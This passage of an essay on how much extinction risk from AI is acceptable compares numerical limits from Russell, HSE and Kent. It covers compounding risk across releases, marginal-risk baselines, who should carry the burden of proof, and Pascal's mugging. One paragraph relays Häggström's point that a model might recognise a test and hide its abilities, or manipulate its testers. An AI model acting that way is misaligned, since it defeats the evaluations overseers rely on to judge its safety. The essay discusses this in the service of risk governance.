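| Russell's looser figure | 1 in 100 million a year | 80 a year |
| Russell's stricter figure | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
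| HSE's limit for large accidents, extended | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year |
| Kent's limit, without future generations | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |

No leading developer or government appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the risk of extinction from AI. Aviation has long had one for its own disasters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a US limit of one in a billion per hour of flight for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model becomes good enough at, say, helping people make biological weapons, the developer has to add safeguards. These thresholds are useful, but they don't specify how much danger may remain after that. In 2026 Russell was still asking governments to "set acceptable levels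 of risk for each type of consequence", as NDTV reported.

There also seems to be no good survey of what risk the public would accept. Pollsters usually ask how worried people are or how likely they think a catastrophe is, but someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still refuse to accept any chance of it. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk therefore remains untested.

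### Taking a small risk many times

A limit that seems tolerable once can be disastrous as a general rule. Häggström points out that if 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from OpenAI's rivals. If each release had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

so humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one would have to carry less than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of disaster.

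Real releases aren't independent. Surviving one might show that a safety method works, which would make the next less dangerous. But the next model might also be so much more capable that the method fails. In either case, the limit should apply to the total risk from all developers, not to each model separately.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how many developers increasingly measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and choose different baselines. If the baseline is what other companies have already released, each company can truthfully say that its model adds very little risk, while the total risk keeps growing.

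Even a small yearly risk adds up. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year would give humanity only an even chance of lasting another 7,000 years. At one in a billion a year, that rises to nearly 700 million years. People who care about later generations therefore have a strong reason to prefer something like Russell's figures, unless the risk will last only a short time.

### Who has to prove it

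A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a project meets it. Estimates of the risk from AI rest on disputed judgements, so some people conclude that numerical limits are pointless.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that AI is not so different from other risky decisions. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers warned NASA against launching. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but managers still had to decide whether to launch. When the possible disaster is big enough, even a disputed warning from competent people deserves a serious answer.

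Häggström and Russell think developers should have to show convincingly, before they deploy a model, that the risk is small. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on developers, because they create the danger, know most about their systems and profit from them. The Proactionary Principle would put it on people who want restrictions, but critics outside a company can hardly prove that a secret model is dangerous.

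Häggström doesn't think developers can currently meet the burden. They can't test a model in every situation it will face. A model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do, so we can trust the results only if we can already trust the model. Testing also carries some risk, because a very persuasive model could manipulate its testers.

Kent's work on colliders suggests a rule for cases where estimates of a risk vary widely. If someone can guarantee only that the risk is below some figure, he says, we should ask whether we would go ahead if it were exactly that figure. HSE notes that decisions based on worst cases can overstate risks and give up benefits for very little in return. Kent's rule is more suitable for extinction than for ordinary hazards such as faulty ladders, because nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction.

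Demanding too much proof can also be dangerous. Aaronson's example is nuclear power. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists who were sure they were saving the world helped make it so expensive that countries burned more coal and gas instead, which worsened climate change. Ord and colleagues' argument adds to this worry, because a limit of one in a billion might be impossible for any AI company to meet, however safe its system was, and would then amount to a ban.

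Aaronson's example is a good reason to compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting, but it doesn't show that builders should decide for themselves when they have proved enough. A regulator could set a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the looser of Russell's figures, and ask experts with no stake in the company to judge the evidence. People would still disagree about the probabilities, but the regulator wouldn't need to settle that disagreement to reject a builder who personally believes the risk is 10%.

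### Very small probabilities

Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He thinks the figure deserves very serious weight, but he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger threatens to use magic to kill a trillion trillion people unless you hand over your wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, handing over the wallet comes out as the better choice in a simple expected-value calculation.

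However, one in a million isn't that kind of probability. HSE uses it for gas leaks, and aircraft designers work with one in a billion. The 8 billion people at risk are also real, unlike the mugger's victims. If we count only them, a 1 in 10³⁰ risk of extinction means 8 × 10⁻²¹ expected deaths, which we can safely ignore.

The calculation gives extreme results mostly when it includes possible future people. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a one in a million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Bostrom has also made much larger estimates, which assume that people settle other galaxies or live as computer uploads. Häggström notes that on some of these estimates, even a 1 in 10³⁰ risk means an expected loss of trillions of lives, and that anyone who took the calculation literally would be afraid to cross the street. A person can reject that conclusion and still think that 8,000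 expected deaths among people alive today are too many.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the objection has little to do with AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster people claim are far from tiny. Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophic harm at 25%, more than twelve times Aaronson's Faust parameter.
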